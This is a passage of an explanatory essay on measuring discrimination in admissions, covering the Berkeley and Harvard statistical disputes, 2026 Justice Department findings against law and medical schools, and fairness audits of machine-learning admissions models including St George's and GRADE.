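If male and female applicants were about equally qualified, the Berkeley figures show that most departments did not favor men. It is less clear whether the university as a whole treated women fairly. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) draw a causal diagram in which gender affects admission both directly and through the applicant's choice of department. The direct effect is unfair, but the effect through department choice could be fair or unfair, depending on why women choose departments that admit few applicants and why those departments admit so few.

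If women prefer certain subjects, a college may reasonably say that it did not cause the resulting gap. If society has discouraged them from other subjects, the gap may still be unfair, even though the college did not cause it. Bickel and colleagues took roughly this view of Berkeley, where they thought women's earlier education and socialisation had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If a college lowered the admission rates of departments because women chose them, adjusting for department would hide the college's own discrimination. All three cases could produce the same table of admission rates.

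Failing to adjust can hide discrimination too. Salimi and colleagues describe an invented college where department A admits 80% of men and 20% of women, while department B does the reverse. The college as a whole admits 32% of each sex, because four-fifths of the men apply to B and four-fifths of the women to A. Demographic parity holds exactly, and only a comparison within departments shows that both discriminate.

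### The two opposite errors

Their other invented college has two departments that admit every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, so the overall admission rates are equal. But the few men who apply to department A are all qualified, compared with 80% of the women. In department B, 44% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. An investigator who adjusted for department alone would find a large bias against women in both, although neither department considered sex. The gap would disappear if the investigator also adjusted for qualifications.

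Economists call this omitted-variable bias. When the investigator leaves a legitimate factor out of the regression, its effect shows up as an effect of group membership. The bias can create the appearance of discrimination, as here, or hide real discrimination if the disadvantaged group is stronger on the missing factor. At Berkeley, the women who applied to department A may have been unusually well qualified, which would explain their 82% admission rate without favoritism.

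The opposite error is to include a factor that is a product of discrimination. Suppose university staff rate every applicant's character and mark down a third of group B's applicants because of their group, and the university then rejects everyone with a low rating. A regression that includes the rating will show that equally rated applicants have the same chance of admission in both groups. The group variable adds nothing to the prediction because the rating already includes the effect of the discrimination.

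An investigator who distrusts a rating can run the model with and without it. The evidence of discrimination is stronger if a gap remains in both versions and weaker if neither shows one. If the gap appears only when the rating is left out, its interpretation depends on whether the rating measures something real, which can't be determined from the regression.

### The Harvard trial

The lawsuit that led to the 2023 ruling went to trial in Boston in 2018. Harvard acknowledged that it gave some preference to Black and Hispanic applicants, which was then legal. Students for Fair Admissions, the organisation that sued, also claimed that Harvard penalised Asian American applicants relative to White ones, and the statistical dispute was mostly about this claim.

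The organisation hired Peter Arcidiacono, an economist at Duke University. Harvard hired David Card of Berkeley, who later won a Nobel prize for other work. Both fitted logistic regressions to Harvard's records of roughly 150,000 American applicants over six years, including the ratings that admissions officers gave for academic, extracurricular and athletic achievement. Both left out the officers' overall rating, since Harvard accepted that it could take race into account. They disagreed about much of the rest:

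| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni and of staff, and applicants on the dean's interest list | Left out of the main sample | Included |
| Parents' occupations | Left out | Included |
| Six years of data | Combined in one model | A separate model for each year |
| Asian American applicants compared with similar White ones | Substantially lower chance of admission | No statistically significant difference on average |

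In an example from Arcidiacono's report, an Asian American man who was not from a disadvantaged background had a 25% chance of admission. If he were White and everything else in his file were the same, his chance would have been 35%. The odds ratio is about 1.6. In Card's model, the average effect of being Asian American was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Arcidiacono and Card disagreed mainly about the personal rating. Admissions officers used it to summarise qualities such as kindness, courage and integrity, which they judged from essays, recommendations and interviews. Asian American applicants had stronger academic ratings than White applicants on average but weaker personal ratings. Arcidiacono argued that race influenced the personal rating, so including it in the model would hide part of the penalty. Card argued that the rating contained information on essays and recommendations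 that was not available in any other form, so leaving it out would cause omitted-variable bias.

Five economists, including Glenn Loury and Michael Keane, supported Arcidiacono's choice in a brief quoted by The College Fix, a conservative news site. They said that the treatment of the personal rating had "the largest effect of any modeling decision" on the estimated discrimination. *Brief of Economists as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (2021), filed on the same side at the Supreme Court, argued that the models show discrimination once they account for all the relevant observable characteristics. On the other side, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) defended Card's methods as sound and rejected the criticisms of them. Akerlof, Baum and colleagues (2022), including three Nobel laureates, backed Harvard at the Supreme Court. Eminent economists could disagree because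 the choice depends on what the officers were thinking when they assigned the ratings.

The personal rating explains only part of the difference between the two experts' estimates. When Arcidiacono added it to his preferred model, the penalty shrank by less than half. Their choice of applicants also mattered. Athletes, alumni children and the other special categories were about 5% of applicants but roughly 30% of those admitted. Arcidiacono excluded them because Harvard seemed to judge them by different rules, and recruited athletes were almost certain to get in. If Harvard penalised only ordinary applicants, including the others would dilute the estimate. Card included them because everyone competes for the same places, so a model without them leaves out a large part of the class.

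Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She agreed with Card about including the special categories, but considered models with and without the personal rating. She accepted that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than the rest of their observable records would predict. She could not determine how much of this gap came from bias among admissions officers and how much from other sources, such as letters from teachers and school counselors. Without the personal rating, Card's model showed a statistically significant penalty of about a third of a percentage point, when Harvard admitted roughly one applicant in 15. Burroughs did not think this was enough to establish intentional discrimination, and she found no convincing support for it in the testimony or individual files.

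An appeals court upheld her decision in 2020. The Supreme Court then reversed it because Harvard's programme used race at all, so the Court did not have to choose between the two models. No higher court has found that Arcidiacono's estimate was right or that Card's was wrong.

### Asian American applicants at other colleges

In *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2024), Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues analysed 685,709 applications from Asian American and White students to a set of selective American colleges over five years. Asian American applicants had 28% lower odds of getting into at least one of the colleges than White applicants with similar test scores, grades and extracurricular activities. For students of South Asian descent, the odds were 49% lower. If a White applicant had a 20% chance, a similar Asian American applicant with 28%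 lower odds would have about a 15% chance.

The researchers had no data on admissions decisions, so they inferred them, partly from where students enrolled. They also lacked much of what admissions officers read, so omitted factors could account for some of the gap. They identified two probable causes. White applicants were much more likely to be the children of alumni, whom many of these colleges openly favored. The colleges also seemed less likely to admit people from regions where a large share of the applicants were Asian American. According to Lee and colleagues, these factors explained only part of the disparity.

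Adjusting for alumni parents raises the same question as adjusting for department choice at Berkeley. An investigator who wants to know whether officers treat Asian American and White applicants differently because of race should compare alumni children with alumni children. But an investigator who wants to know how the college's policies affect Asian American applicants should not adjust for alumni parents, because the preference for alumni children is one of those policies. Lee and colleagues describe a similar pattern for income in research by Chetty and others. Students from the richest 1% of families were more likely to get into the Ivy League and similar colleges, mostly because of athletic recruitment, alumni parents and high non-academic ratings.

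### The Justice Department's findings in 2026

In 2026 the US Justice Department accused several medical and law schools of favoring Black and Hispanic applicants in violation of the 2023 ruling. Federal agencies had by then dropped liability for policies that merely have unequal effects, so the department has to show that the schools intended to treat applicants differently by race. It presents the statistics as evidence of intent, alongside emails and policy documents.

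On 1 October the Justice Department (2026) announced its finding that the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had rejected White and Asian applicants with the same admission test (LSAT) scores as Black and Hispanic applicants it admitted. In 2024 and 2025 combined, half of the Black applicants the school admitted had scores at or below those of 90% of the White applicants it admitted. The department also alleged that the school designed essay prompts to elicit applicants' race, and that staff told prospective applicants how to reveal it.

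The findings letter to Duke University's law school, the Justice Department's *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), gives these median LSAT scores:

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, 2024 | 164 | 170 | 173 | 172 |
| Admitted, 2025 | 166 | 171 | 173 | 173 |
| Rejected, 2024 | not given | not given | 168 | 167 |
| Rejected, 2025 | not given | not given | 169 | 168 |

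The letter also describes a regression on LSAT scores, undergraduate grades and race. According to this model, a Black applicant in 2025 was about 3.5 times as likely to get in as an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. The department says the preferences were larger in earlier years and declined after the 2023 ruling.

In September the department also found that Berkeley's law school discriminated against White and Asian students (The College Fix, *UC Berkeley Law discriminates against white, Asian students, Justice Department says*, 2026). At Yale's medical school, a Black applicant's odds of getting an interview were up to 29 times those of an Asian applicant with comparable credentials, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Justice Department finds Yale medical school discriminated by race in admissions*. How much that changes an applicant's chance of an interview depends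 on the starting point. Multiplying the odds by 29 would raise a 2% chance to 37% and a 20% chance to 88%.

Some of the other evidence does not hold academic records equal. *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), the Justice Department's letter to the medical school at the University of California, San Diego, reports that the school admitted 5.14% of Black applicants and 1.96% of White applicants in 2025. The median score on the medical school admission test, the MCAT, was 510 for admitted Black students and 516 for admitted White students. The letter asserts that Black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to get in than White and Asian applicants with the same credentials, but it contains no model or table comparing them. Fortune (2026) reports that the evidence on UCLA's medical school included average college grades of 3.72 for Black students admitted in 2024, 3.83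 for White students and 3.84 for Asian Americans.

### What exam scores can and cannot show

Average scores among admitted students are, by themselves, weak evidence of different admission standards. Groups held to the same cut-off can have different averages because the group with more very high scorers will have the higher average, an effect called infra-marginality. *Obscuring Asian Penalty with Illusions of Black Bonus*, in the UCLA Law Review, lists reliance on the average test scores of admitted students among the fallacies in arguments about affirmative action.

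The Justice Department's statement that UCLA Law admitted some applicants and rejected others with the same LSAT score is not much stronger. Any school that also considers grades, essays and experience will do this within every race. The department nevertheless concludes that the rejected White and Asian applicants would "plainly" have got in if they had been Black or Hispanic. To support that, it would have to show that applicants with the same score had different chances depending on their race, and that the rest of their files didn't explain the difference.

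The Duke figures are harder to dismiss because a school that ranked applicants mainly by LSAT score could not reject White and Asian applicants with a median of 167 to 169 and admit Black applicants with a median of 164 to 166. At San Diego, Black applicants had lower scores but a higher admission rate, which also suggests that something other than scores worked in their favor. The scores don't show whether that was race or a factor correlated with race.

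Changing the example pool shows how large a gap such a factor can create. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 0.6, 40 of the 400 in group A and 160 of the 400 in group B come from poor families. Without considering anyone's group, the university admits these 200 applicants, then fills the other 400 places by lottery among the 600 applicants with a score of 0.9. Among applicants with a score of 0.6, it admits 10% of group A and 40% of group B, an odds ratio of 6. An investigator who compared applicants by score alone would find a strong preference for group B, but the gap would vanish once the model included family income.

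The medical school at the University of California, Davis has such a policy. Its "Davis Scale" combines eight measures of socioeconomic disadvantage, such as parents' income and education, and the school considers it alongside grades and MCAT scores. The Justice Department's *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a letter to Davis with the same title as the one to San Diego, reproduces a simulation by the school's admissions dean. In the simulation, the dean admitted the top 5% of a pool in which 22% of applicants were from under-represented minorities. Minority applicants made up 10.7% of the class under the academic ranking, 15.3% after an adjustment for disadvantage and 22.7% after doubling the adjustment. Average grades fell only from 3.88 to 3.83.

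The department treats the Davis Scale as a proxy for race, citing the dean's remark that class overlaps so much with race that "that's how we skirted the issue". It makes the same argument about San Diego's "hardship" category, quoting emails in which staff discussed how to select more minority applicants. If the department is right, an investigator should not adjust for hardship, because the school chose it to produce the racial gap. But if hardship is a legitimate factor, leaving it out makes the school look more discriminatory than it is. A court has to decide whether the school was entitled to use hardship, because a regression can only estimate how much of the gap it explains.

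Some of the documentary evidence does not depend on that decision. The San Diego letter says that in two admissions cycles, reviewers could see applicants' race when rating them for interviews. Before the 2023 ruling, the school also had lower score thresholds for under-represented minorities in one category, although disadvantaged applicants of any race could also qualify. At Duke, by contrast, the school's policy states that reviewers do not see demographic data.

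Duke's estimated preferences fell after 2023, once race had become an unlawful consideration. If unmeasured differences between applicants had caused the whole gap, it should not have shrunk. At least some of the earlier gap therefore probably came from race itself, which Duke could lawfully consider when it chose most of its 2023 class. The remaining gap could come from continued use of race or from the greater weight Duke gave to background factors such as being the first in the family to attend college. The department says that race-neutral factors cannot explain the remaining gap, but the only model it describes in the letter has LSAT scores, grades and race.

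### The schools' answers and the experts' criticisms

The schools have mostly responded in general terms. UCLA Law told the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, that it admits people through a merit-based review and is confident in the process (*DOJ accuses UCLA School of Law of racially discriminating in admissions processes*, 2026). Duke Law said it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law (Associated Press, *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants*, 2026). The Davis medical school "strongly disagrees" that its practices are discriminatory (Insurance Journal, *DOJ Accuses UC Davis School of Medicine of Racial Discrimination in Admissions*, 2026). According to a summary by Duke Law, Yale says it reviews applicants individually and has no racial quotas or preferences, although it was discussing a possible settlement in July. These replies do not explain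 the figures. The department says San Diego produced nothing when asked to explain the differences in scores and grades.

The journalist Olivia Sanchez (2026) points out in *DOJ Accuses UCLA Law School of Discrimination in Admissions* that the 2023 opinion allows universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. The opinion also warns universities not to use essays to restore the system it banned. An essay prompt that elicits race therefore doesn't show by itself whether a university uses the answers lawfully.

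Sanchez also reports that experts have criticised some of the investigations and findings letters as inadequate. Times Higher Education's *Medical School admissions investigated by US government* (2026) says experts question the evidence and the analysis. Balls and Strikes' *Trump DOJ* (2026), a commentary from a progressive legal site, accuses the administration of treating the mere presence of students of color at elite schools as proof of discrimination. This accusation does not fairly describe the letters that cite internal documents and compare applicants with similar scores, but it is a reasonable complaint about the use of raw admission rates.

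A recent case suggests how a court might treat a model with few variables. When Students for Fair Admissions sued the US Naval Academy, the court found that the organisation's regression did not account for many factors the academy considered. Secretariat, the firm of the academy's expert, reports this in *Litigating the Impact of Race*. The expert had argued that the model suffered from omitted-variable bias. The Justice Department has the applicant-level data to test that objection at Duke. It could add first-generation status, work experience and reviewers' ratings to its regression, and report the gap with and without the factors it considers proxies for race.

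## Audits of admissions data in which the metrics disagreed

The regressions at Harvard and Duke tested decisions that people had already made. Researchers have also audited models that could make or guide such decisions, computing several metrics on the same predictions. In four recent audits, the same model passed some metrics and failed others. Two of the audits examined models trained on admissions decisions, and the other two examined models trained on students' later results.

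Audits of real applicants' files are rare. *Fair and Transparent Student Admission Prediction Using Machine Learning Models* (Raftopoulos, Davrazos and Kotsiantis, 2024) reports good fairness results for logistic regression. But one of its three datasets is synthetic, another has little documentation, and the third comes from a 1991 survey of law schools, so the results are a poor guide to how a model would treat today's applicants.

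### Direct admission to a science school

Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, modelled decisions at the School of Science of a large urban university in Indianapolis. About 11,600 people applied while the university required test scores, and about 7,900 after it made them optional in 2021. The label was whether the school admitted an applicant directly, so anyone who got into the university but not the school counted as rejected.

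The model was a linear support vector machine, which weights each input, adds up the results and predicts admission if the total is high enough. The inputs included grades, test scores, gender, race and whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college. Van Busum and Fang treated any gap between groups of more than five percentage points as bias, a threshold they describe as somewhat subjective.

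With tests required, the results by race were:

| | Non-White | White | Gap | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.3% | 88.4% | 1.1 points | Yes |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | 86.5% | 92.1% | 5.6 points | No |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 11.3% | 19.7% | 8.4 points | No |
| Brier score | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.004 | Yes |

The accuracy figures come from one random split of the data into training and test applicants. The other rows are averages over 500 splits.

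Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the school's decisions, so wrongful rejections and wrongful admissions lower it equally. Among applicants the school had admitted, the model rejected more of the non-White applicants than of the White ones. Among those the school had rejected, it admitted more of the White applicants. These differences nearly offset each other, so overall accuracy was similar for the two groups.

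The published rates imply that the school had directly admitted about 45% of non-White applicants and 64% of White applicants. The ratio is about 0.7, so the school's own decisions, made without a model, fail the four-fifths rule.

The model also used information that the school's rule ignored. When the university required tests, direct admission depended on a score of at least 1080 and a grade average of at least 3.0. Yet scrambling the gender data reduced the model's performance almost as much as scrambling the grades. A linear model cannot exactly reproduce a rule with two separate minimums, and this one may have used gender to make up some of the difference. A school that replaced its rule with this model would start taking gender into account without having decided to.

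### A gender gap that appeared only on average

Van Busum and Fang combined all 19,500 applicants and deleted the test scores to simulate a larger test-optional pool. Accuracy fell to 80%, which is unsurprising because the school had used those scores to decide on more than half of the applicants.

In a single split, the false positive rate was 29.7% for men and 32.9% for women. The 3.2-point gap was within the limit, so an auditor who used only that split would have cleared the model. Averaged over 500 splits, the rates were 28.9% and 34.5%, and the 5.6-point gap exceeded the limit.

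The deleted test scores probably explain much of the gap. Women made up 61% of the earlier applicants who met the minimums for grades and tests, but 68% of those who would have met the later, test-optional standard. Many women evidently had high grades but test scores just below the minimum. A model given only the grades predicts admission for them, and the audit counts each prediction as an error because the school rejected the applicant. The same school would have admitted some of these "false positives" a few years later.

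### Whether high accuracy reconciles the metrics

Van Busum and Fang also compared average scores across groups, a metric called balance. Nearly all the gaps in balance and Brier scores were under five points, even where the error rates failed the fairness test. Van Busum and Fang attribute these small gaps to the model's high accuracy, citing Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem that calibration and balance can both hold if prediction is perfect.

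The reported figures give this claim little support. As the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, the racial gap in average scores narrowed from 5.9 to 4.4 points among applicants it predicted would be rejected, but widened from 2.6 to 4.7 points among those it predicted would be admitted.

A better explanation is that Van Busum and Fang measured a different kind of balance from the one in the theorem. The theorem's balance compares applicants who actually belong to the same class, here those the school admitted or those it rejected. Van Busum and Fang grouped applicants by what the model predicted. Balance within predicted classes can hold exactly even when base rates differ and the model makes many mistakes.

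In the example pool, suppose the university interviews everyone who scored 0.6, in both groups, and finds that half have a 90% chance of success and half a 30% chance. Group A then has 600 people at 0.9 and 400 at 0.3, while group B has 400 and 600. If the model predicts success for everyone at 0.9, the average score in both groups is 0.9 among predicted successes and 0.3 among predicted failures. The scores are calibrated, and the model is right only 80% of the time. But among people who would succeed, the average score is 0.79 in A and 0.70 in B, as expected from the theorem.

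A rough calculation suggests that the Indianapolis model had the same hidden gap. If scores within each predicted class did not depend on the school's actual decision, the racial gap would be about 7 points among applicants the school admitted and 11 among those it rejected, both over the limit.

The similar Brier scores are not good evidence of equal calibration either. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out how it breaks down:

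Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination here means how well the scores separate the two outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. In the original example pool, both groups have perfectly calibrated scores and equal discrimination, but the Brier score is 0.174 in A and 0.198 in B because B's base rate is closer to 50%, which makes its outcomes harder to predict. Two groups could also have equal Brier scores but unequal calibration, if differences in discrimination or uncertainty offset the difference in calibration.

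### A neural network for graduate admissions

*Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems* (Prakash, 2025), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, used 9,315 applications for master's and doctoral places in computer science at a large public research university. Prakash trained a small neural network on decisions from 2014 to 2022 and tested it on 1,486 applications from 2024. The network predicted the decision correctly 74% of the time. The department accepted about 36% of applicants over the decade, so a model that rejected everyone would have been right about 64% of the time.

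The thesis separates bias in the data from bias in the model by computing the ratio of admission rates for both the department's decisions and the model's predictions. Prakash accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and differences in true positive rates of up to 10 percentage points.

| Groups compared | Ratio in past decisions | Ratio in the model | Difference in true positive rates in the model |
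|---|---|---|---|
| Women and gender-neutral applicants / men | 0.96 | 1.29 | +21 points |
| Other races / Asian and White | 1.24 | 1.35 | −1 point |
| Hispanic / not Hispanic | 0.86 | 0.84 | +2 points |
| Non-citizens / US citizens | 0.34 | 0.25 | −54 points |
| Older / younger | 0.83 | 0.96 | −11 points |

When applicants are grouped by race, the model fails on admission rates but passes on true positive rates. When they are grouped by age, the admission rates are almost equal, but the model fails on true positive rates because it identifies a smaller share of the older applicants whom the department had accepted.

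The model widened the gap in admission rates between citizens and non-citizens. The ratios and differences in the thesis imply that the department had admitted about 73% of citizens and 25% of non-citizens, while the model would admit 93% and 23%. Few applicants were citizens, and the model seems to have treated the department's strong tendency to admit them almost as a rule.

The model's gender ratio of 1.29 means that it favored women, because the ratio divides the rate for women and gender-neutral applicants by the rate for men. The thesis instead says that the model strongly favored men and amplified the bias by 551%. That percentage compares the ratios' distances from 1, which grew from 0.045 to 0.291, and does not reflect the ratio's move from below 1 to above 1.

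### Corrections that helped one group and hurt another

Prakash then tried two corrections. Reweighting changes how much each past applicant counts in training:

weight = share of applicants in the group × share with that decision ÷ share with both

Citizens had a high admission rate, so an admitted citizen would count for about half an applicant and a rejected citizen for more than two. Prakash chose the weights to correct for citizenship, which had the largest gap. The other method, calibrated equalised odds, leaves the trained model alone and alters its predictions, separately for each attribute. The table gives the ratio of admission rates after each correction:

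| Groups compared | Model | After reweighting for citizenship | After altering predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and gender-neutral applicants / men | 1.29 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| Other races / Asian and White | 1.35 | 2.21 | 1.17 |
| Non-citizens / US citizens | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Older / younger | 0.96 | 2.35 | infinite |

Reweighting widened the citizenship gap, although the thesis's summary lists this as an improvement. The retrained model would admit about 97% of citizens and 8% of non-citizens. The weights should have narrowed the gap, so either something went wrong in the retraining or the model is too unstable to correct by reweighting. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, so a university that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

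For gender, reweighting reduced the difference in true positive rates from 21 points to 4, but the ratio of admission rates went from too high to too low.

Altering the predictions worked best for race. The gaps in true and false positive rates fell to 0.0000, a result so exact that someone should repeat the test. The model's admission rates also fell, from about 28% and 38% to 16% and 19%, so a department with a fixed number of places would have had to fill many of them some other way.

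For age, the ratio became infinite because the altered model admitted none of the younger applicants and 28% of the older ones.

### ACT's five ratios

In a study for ACT, Sanchez tested models that predicted whether students would average at least a C in their first year. The test set had 1,413 students. Sanchez compared groups by five ratios and accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The table compares Black with White students and shows ratios outside that range in bold. All the models also used the student's sex, family income and some facts about the high school.

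| Ratio, Black to White | School grades | ACT score | Both, with race | Both, without race | Boosted trees, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.794** | **0.781** | 0.801 | **0.800** | **0.780** |
| True positive rate | 0.848 | 0.926 | 0.865 | 0.892 | 0.843 |
| False positive rate | **0.724** | 0.894 | **0.746** | 0.824 | **0.742** |
| Success among predicted successes | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
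| Share predicted to reach a C | **0.799** | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.855 | 0.803 |

The boosted trees, the "fairness-aware" model, were trained with extra weight on under-represented groups but did no better than the regressions. The false positive rate was the only metric that failed between the lowest and highest income bands, and it failed in every model except the one that used ACT scores without grades.

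Some of these verdicts depend on very few people. The published figures are detailed enough to recover many of the counts. Both models classified 120 of the 173 Black students correctly. The model with race classified 847 of the 978 White students correctly, and the model without it classified 848 correctly. That difference of one student moved the accuracy ratio from just above 0.8 to just below it.

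About 53 Black students in the test set fell short of a C. The model with race wrongly predicted a C for about 35 of them and the model without race for about 38. That difference of three students accounts for most of the change from a failing false positive ratio to a passing one. Only five Asian students fell short of a C. One model predicted a C for all five, giving a ratio of 1.13, and another predicted a C for four, giving a ratio of 0.92.

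The accuracy ratio also reveals little about the models. About 69% of Black students and 87% of White students reached a C, so predicting that every student would reach a C would also give a ratio of about 0.80. That prediction would be as accurate overall as the best model, which classified 1,175 students in the test set correctly, the same number as reached a C. All three models that combined grades and ACT scores predicted that about 95% of students would reach a C, including roughly 85% of those who fell short.

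Sanchez concludes that the ACT-only model was generally the fairest, and recommends that colleges use ACT scores together with grades. ACT sells the test. The ACT-only model failed the fewest ratios, but it fitted the training data worst of the four regressions. A model that distinguishes less well between students will tend to predict a C for nearly all of them, which alone pulls the true positive, false positive and predicted-success ratios towards 1. Some of the ACT-only model's apparent fairness may therefore come from weak prediction.

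Sanchez treats a low false positive rate as a disadvantage, because fewer Black students benefit from an over-optimistic prediction. But *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early-warning systems, points out that in such a system a false positive is a struggling student whom the college overlooks. By that standard, the models served Black students better than White ones.

### Four corrections for college-success models

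Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. They used national survey data on students who were in tenth grade in 2002 and later attended a four-year college. They tested four kinds of model, each on 30 random splits of the data, and the average accuracy was 77%. They published error rates by race for one of the models, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

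| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 73% | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Graduates predicted to fail | 6% | 19% | 21% | 12% |
| Non-graduates predicted to succeed | 73% | 33% | 28% | 65% |
| All students misclassified | 24% | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| Success among predicted successes | 78% | 76% | 83% | 77% |

The random forest tested by Gándara and colleagues misclassified about a quarter of every group, and slightly more White students than anyone else. Their conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, and make more errors about them, is therefore wrong for this model. Their concern about equal opportunity is sound, because Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate were much more likely than White or Asian graduates to have been predicted not to, and in admissions a student with that prediction would lose a place.

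The American Educational Research Association, which publishes the journal, made the error rate sound worse in *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024). It reported that the models incorrectly predict success for White students 65% of the time, but that rate applies only to White students who did not graduate. The models incorrectly predict success for about 18% of all White students.

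The researchers then tested four corrections on the random forest:

| Correction | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives graduates from disadvantaged groups more weight in training | Little change |
| Disparate impact remover | Shifts the other inputs until their distributions overlap across groups | Smaller gaps, especially for Black students, but Asian students kept much of their advantage |
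| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Retrains repeatedly, changing the weights to meet a fairness condition | The largest improvement overall, on all four metrics tested |
| Meta fair classifier | Trains the model under chosen fairness conditions | Smaller gaps in error rates, but not in the share predicted to succeed |

None of the corrections removed all the disparities. One reason may be that the software could handle only two groups at a time, which meant combining White with Asian students, and Black with Hispanic and multiracial students. A correction that narrows the gap between the two combined groups can leave gaps within them.

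Most of the corrections lowered accuracy by one or two points. The meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is odd, because adding a constraint to a well-trained model should not make it much more accurate. Perhaps the original forest was far from the best model for these data. The classifier's results also varied more from one split to the next, so a college would want to see them repeated before relying on them.

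### Patterns across the audits

In all four audits, where the gaps were largest, the group with the higher base rate had both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate. In Prakash's model, for instance, the true positive rate was 54 points higher for citizens and the false positive rate about 66 points higher. Infra-marginality alone can produce such gaps, so they are weak evidence that a model misjudges anyone. The gender gap in Prakash's model is more suspicious because the base rates cannot explain it. Women had a slightly lower admission rate than men in the data, yet their true and false positive rates were higher.

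The verdicts also depended on whether the auditors expressed a gap as a ratio or a difference. In Sanchez's model with race, the true positive rates were about 85% for Black students and 98% for White students. Their ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but the 13-point difference is more than twice what Van Busum and Fang allow. Prakash's gender gap in admission rates fails as a ratio of 1.29 but passes as a difference of 7 points. An auditor who chose the tolerance after seeing the results could often reach either verdict.

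The studies that tested corrections found that one metric or group could improve while another got worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that a study reporting only one metric can hide this trade-off. Reweighting would have looked like a success if Prakash had reported only the true positive rate by gender.

No audit checked calibration score by score. The nearest substitute is the success rate among predicted successes, which Sanchez reports.

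None of the models filled a fixed number of places. Each classified people as likely or unlikely to succeed, and the random forest predicted success for more than 80% of White students. A university that admits one applicant in five would need a much higher cut-off, where the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller. To find out, an auditor would have to recompute the metrics at the university's actual cut-off.

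## Biased and missing outcomes

Error rates depend on both the model and the label. When the label is the committee's own decision, as in Van Busum and Fang's audit, a model that exactly copies a biased committee passes equalised odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

Suppose the committee in the example pool undervalues group B. It admits only 100 of the 200 people in group B who scored 0.9 and gives the other 100 places to people in group A who scored 0.6. One model copies these decisions exactly, and another admits the 600 highest scorers. The table shows the results for each model when the label is the committee's decision and when the label is success.

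| A / B | Copy, judged by decisions | Copy, judged by success | Highest scores, judged by decisions | Highest scores, judged by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 63.6% / 16.7% | 80% / 100% | 54.5% / 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 23.5% / 2.2% | 0% / 11.1% | 11.8% / 4.3% |
| Positive label among those admitted | 100% / 100% | 84% / 90% | 100% / 50% | 90% / 90% |

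An auditor who used the committee's decisions as the label would approve the model that copies them, and would think the other model favored group B, because it admits 100 people from B whom the committee rejected. The only suspicious thing about the copy would be its admission rates, 50% in A and 10% in B.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a medical school in London, screened its applicants with a program like this in the 1980s. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, wrote it to save time and make the assessors' decisions more consistent. The first screening decided most cases. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written application alone, and about 70% of those it interviewed got an offer.

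Franglen studied how the assessors chose applicants, then wrote a program with rules that imitated their choices. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the applicants, and the results matched 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth (Lowry and Macpherson, *A Blot on the Profession*, British Medical Journal, 1988).

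Some staff later reviewed the program and noticed that names and birthplaces affected the score. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found that an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex. At the usual rate of offers after interview, about 40 of those 60 would have received one, though borderline candidates may do worse than average at interview.

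The commission found St George's guilty of discrimination but did not serve it with a formal notice. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what the assessors were already doing. The school had treated the high agreement rate as proof that the program could replace them, but a program that discriminated less would have agreed with them slightly less. Removing the penalties would have changed at most about 120 decisions a year, or 6% of the total, with 60 people gaining interviews and 60 others losing them.

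Comparing St George's with other schools would not have exposed the problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without the share among applicants, which nobody collected. The commission could prove discrimination because Franglen had written the penalties into the program as explicit rules.

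### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE for PhD admissions. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built it by training a logistic regression on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 and the committee's decisions on them. GRADE estimated the probability that the committee would admit each new applicant and converted this into a score from 0 to 5, like the ones reviewers gave.

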